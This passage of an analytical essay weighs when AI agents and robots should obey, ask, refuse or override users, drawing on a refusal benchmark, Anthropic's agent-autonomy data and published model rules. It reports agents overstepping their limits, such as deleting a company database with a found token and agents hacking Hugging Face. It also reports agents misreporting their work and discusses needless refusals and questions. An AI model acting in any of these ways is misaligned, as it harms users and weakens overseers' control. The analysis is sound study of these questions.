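Removing the options to ask and to propose an alternative worsened the results most. The harm rate with familiar people rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of the robot's refusals that were justified with the share of cases calling for refusal in which it refused, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. This supports giving a robot options besides complying and refusing. But the simulated person's answers always reduce the noise, so the result covers only the case where asking always helps.

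Two features of the benchmark make its scores hard to interpret. First, it uses a threshold to judge whether a refusal is justified, and that threshold changes with the person's trust and mood. Kuzmenko and Shvai want the robot to refuse more readily when the person is distrustful or upset, but their formula raises the threshold in those cases, which seems to have the opposite effect. Second, the paper's tables treat higher trust scores as better, although Kuzmenko and Shvai estimate that trust is balanced at about 0.70 and excessive above that. All four trained robots scored at least 0.94 with familiar people.

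The trust model comes from a survey of 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine. Each read ten short scenarios in which someone asked a robot to do something clearly risky. In one, a supervisor told it to carry a crate above its rated capacity. The robot either complied, refused with an expression of concern, or refused and offered to fetch a dolly. Participants rated their trust in the robot on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. They considered the robot safest when it offered an alternative and most empathic when it expressed concern.

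People evidently approve of a refusal when they can see that it is right. The survey included no needless refusals, so it can't show how much trust a robot loses by refusing a harmless order. It also included no plain refusals, so the high ratings may have little to do with how the robot worded its refusal. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. The two findings are compatible if people dislike refusals whose reason they can't see. That dislike would be a problem for a robot that overrides someone because of its own estimate of what she wants.

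### How often software agents ask

Software agents already make these choices in everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its users stop each other. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to classify why each side stopped the work, in samples of 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the commonest reasons:

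| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
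| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

A model in which the robot either obeys an order or overrides it would not account for most of these stops. The agent mainly asks how to carry out an order that leaves many details unspecified, and only about one stop in nine is a request for permission.

People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. According to Anthropic, this is because beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If a third of interruptions are to correct the agent or give it missing context, people do this on roughly 2% to 3% of turns.

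Stepping in afterwards works only for actions that someone can undo. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude, and judged that 0.8% were actions that could not be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action independently had that 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most tasks will have a lower chance and a few a much higher one.

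All these data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and about half of the actions were in software engineering. The data include the number of questions but not whether the questions helped. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product improved over the same months, so this doesn't show that fewer interventions caused better results.

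Whether an agent acts or asks can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. Derner cites a finding that rewording a request can change how often an agent acts on it by tens of percentage points. This is a reason to base the decision on estimated probabilities and losses instead of on the model's response to one prompt.

Derner suggests detecting needless questions during use by tracking the share of the robot's questions after which people confirm their instruction unchanged. A rising share suggests that the robot is asking too often. Nobody would have to label any data, but the measure would also count a question as needless when someone confirms a mistaken order.

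People complain when agents act without asking. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in a way the user hadn't expected. They sorted the complaints into 23 categories, including exceeding the agent's authority, misreporting what it had done and using up resources without making progress. The counts don't measure how common these failures are, because people mostly post about unusual or annoying experiences.

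Mittal and colleagues also cite research on "delegation regret", in which users often regretted an agent's overstepping even when they rated the final result a success. Milli and colleagues' autonomy advantage counts only the value of the action itself. If people also mind that the agent didn't ask, even a correct override has a drawback. In the decision between A and B, let $r$ be the size of that drawback. The threshold then rises from $l/(g+l)$ to $(l+r)/(g+l)$. If $g$ and $l$ are both 2 and $r$ is 1, the robot needs 75% confidence instead of 50%. With the same $g$ and $l$, no override is worthwhile if $r$ is 2 or more.

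### What OpenAI tells its models

Companies also publish rules for when their models should act, ask or refuse. OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent. That means working out what people want and value, and using judgment where this is unclear, instead of following every instruction literally.

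*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's reasons for avoiding both extremes of obedience and autonomy. OpenAI argues that a model that only follows instructions literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated. It considers a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" paternalistic or worse, because the model replaces the person's judgment with its own. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, it may point out that she could regret it, but it may not treat its prediction of her regret as a decision she has already made.

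For orders that affect only the user, this is close to the policy of asking or obeying and never overriding. By the earlier calculation, that policy loses very little as long as the person answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user orders chicken pad thai, and an old email from another restaurant mentions her severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without mentioning it counts as a mistake, and so does adding the note without asking, because she never agreed to share her medical information with this restaurant. By the threshold formula, even a tiny chance of a severe reaction would justify adding the note. The formula accounts for the privacy loss only if the designer included it. Asking lets the user weigh that loss herself, but if she doesn't reply, the model still has to choose what to do.

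In another example, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user has told the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate lava cake, the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and order it if she confirms. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it should order them without asking. Thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. The objection has some force, because the craving that led to the order will often lead her to confirm it. But a model that held her to the earlier rule would have to judge which of her two wishes was the real one, and OpenAI doesn't want it to do that.

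Agents that act for a user get firmer limits. In the example of booking a business trip to London, the model should first propose a budget of \$4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to finish. Once the user approves them, these become deviation limits that the model may not exceed, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. If the only suitable flight brings the total to \$4,050, the model has to ask the user again, and the flight may sell out before she answers.

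Vague orders don't widen the agent's authority. In another example, a user tells the model to use any means to get a \$150 ticket-change fee waived, but the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It should tell the user that it failed and ask whether she is willing to pay.

The model may sometimes act on a guess that it discloses. For instance, it can compare job offers using priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets her correct them. This is a version of complying and reporting, and it suits advice well because she sees the assumptions before acting on the advice.

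The revision also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level, where users couldn't override it, to the user level, where they can explicitly do so. Thezvi regrets this, though he mentions a view that it changes little in practice. A related rule stays at the highest level. The model should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, because an agent that wrongly thinks it is in a test could do real damage.

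OpenAI's *Model Spec* does not require the model to obey every order, and an earlier version (2025) already listed preventing serious harm to users or others among its goals. The rules form a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers can restrict their applications further, and users direct the model within what remains. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the chain is fixed. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The model must also accept correction and shutdown, and it should voice disagreement instead of acting on it.

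OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet these aims, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Thezvi adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. The fee example has an obvious answer, since lying about a death would be wrong for several reasons. The lava cake example is harder because two instructions from the same person conflict.

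### Microsoft's draft code and Anthropic's constitution

In its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, Microsoft puts more weight on human control than on interpreting what the user wants. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code takes precedence over the policies of the business that runs a model, and those take precedence over the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can switch off the requirements for human control. Models must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must stay within their authorised scope.

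Microsoft requires a model to fail a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. In one case, an agent deleted PocketOS's database with an access token it had found on the user's machine. Under a rule like Microsoft's, the agent should have stopped before using the token if nobody had authorised it to do so. It would have needed to recognise that the token lay outside its authority, but not that the deletion would destroy live data. The first judgment is easier, though an agent can also get it wrong.

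For ordinary requests, Microsoft wants models to weigh the risk of enabling harm against the harm of refusing needlessly. Factors include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible, and how directly the request would contribute to it. This weighing resembles CATWAY's comparison of losses but doesn't use numbers, so two models could apply it faithfully and still refuse different requests. Microsoft wants models to always refuse some requests, including those for help with weapons capable of mass harm.

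The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* links the rules to a worry that AI will go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were pursuing a task by means that nobody had approved, rather than overriding a person for her own good. A rule that prefers failing at a task to committing a violation addresses that problem. Microsoft hasn't trained any model on the code yet, and it expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

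Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character than on rules, according to thezvi, who thinks the contrast with the Model Spec has grown. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask the user clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It argues that a model that recognises its own uncertainty and stops adds a safeguard beyond permission systems and human oversight.

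A rule such as a \$4,000 limit is easy to check, and it still applies when the model has misjudged the user. Good character may help where no rule applies, but the model then relies on its own judgment of what the user would want, and it won't ask if it is confident but wrong.
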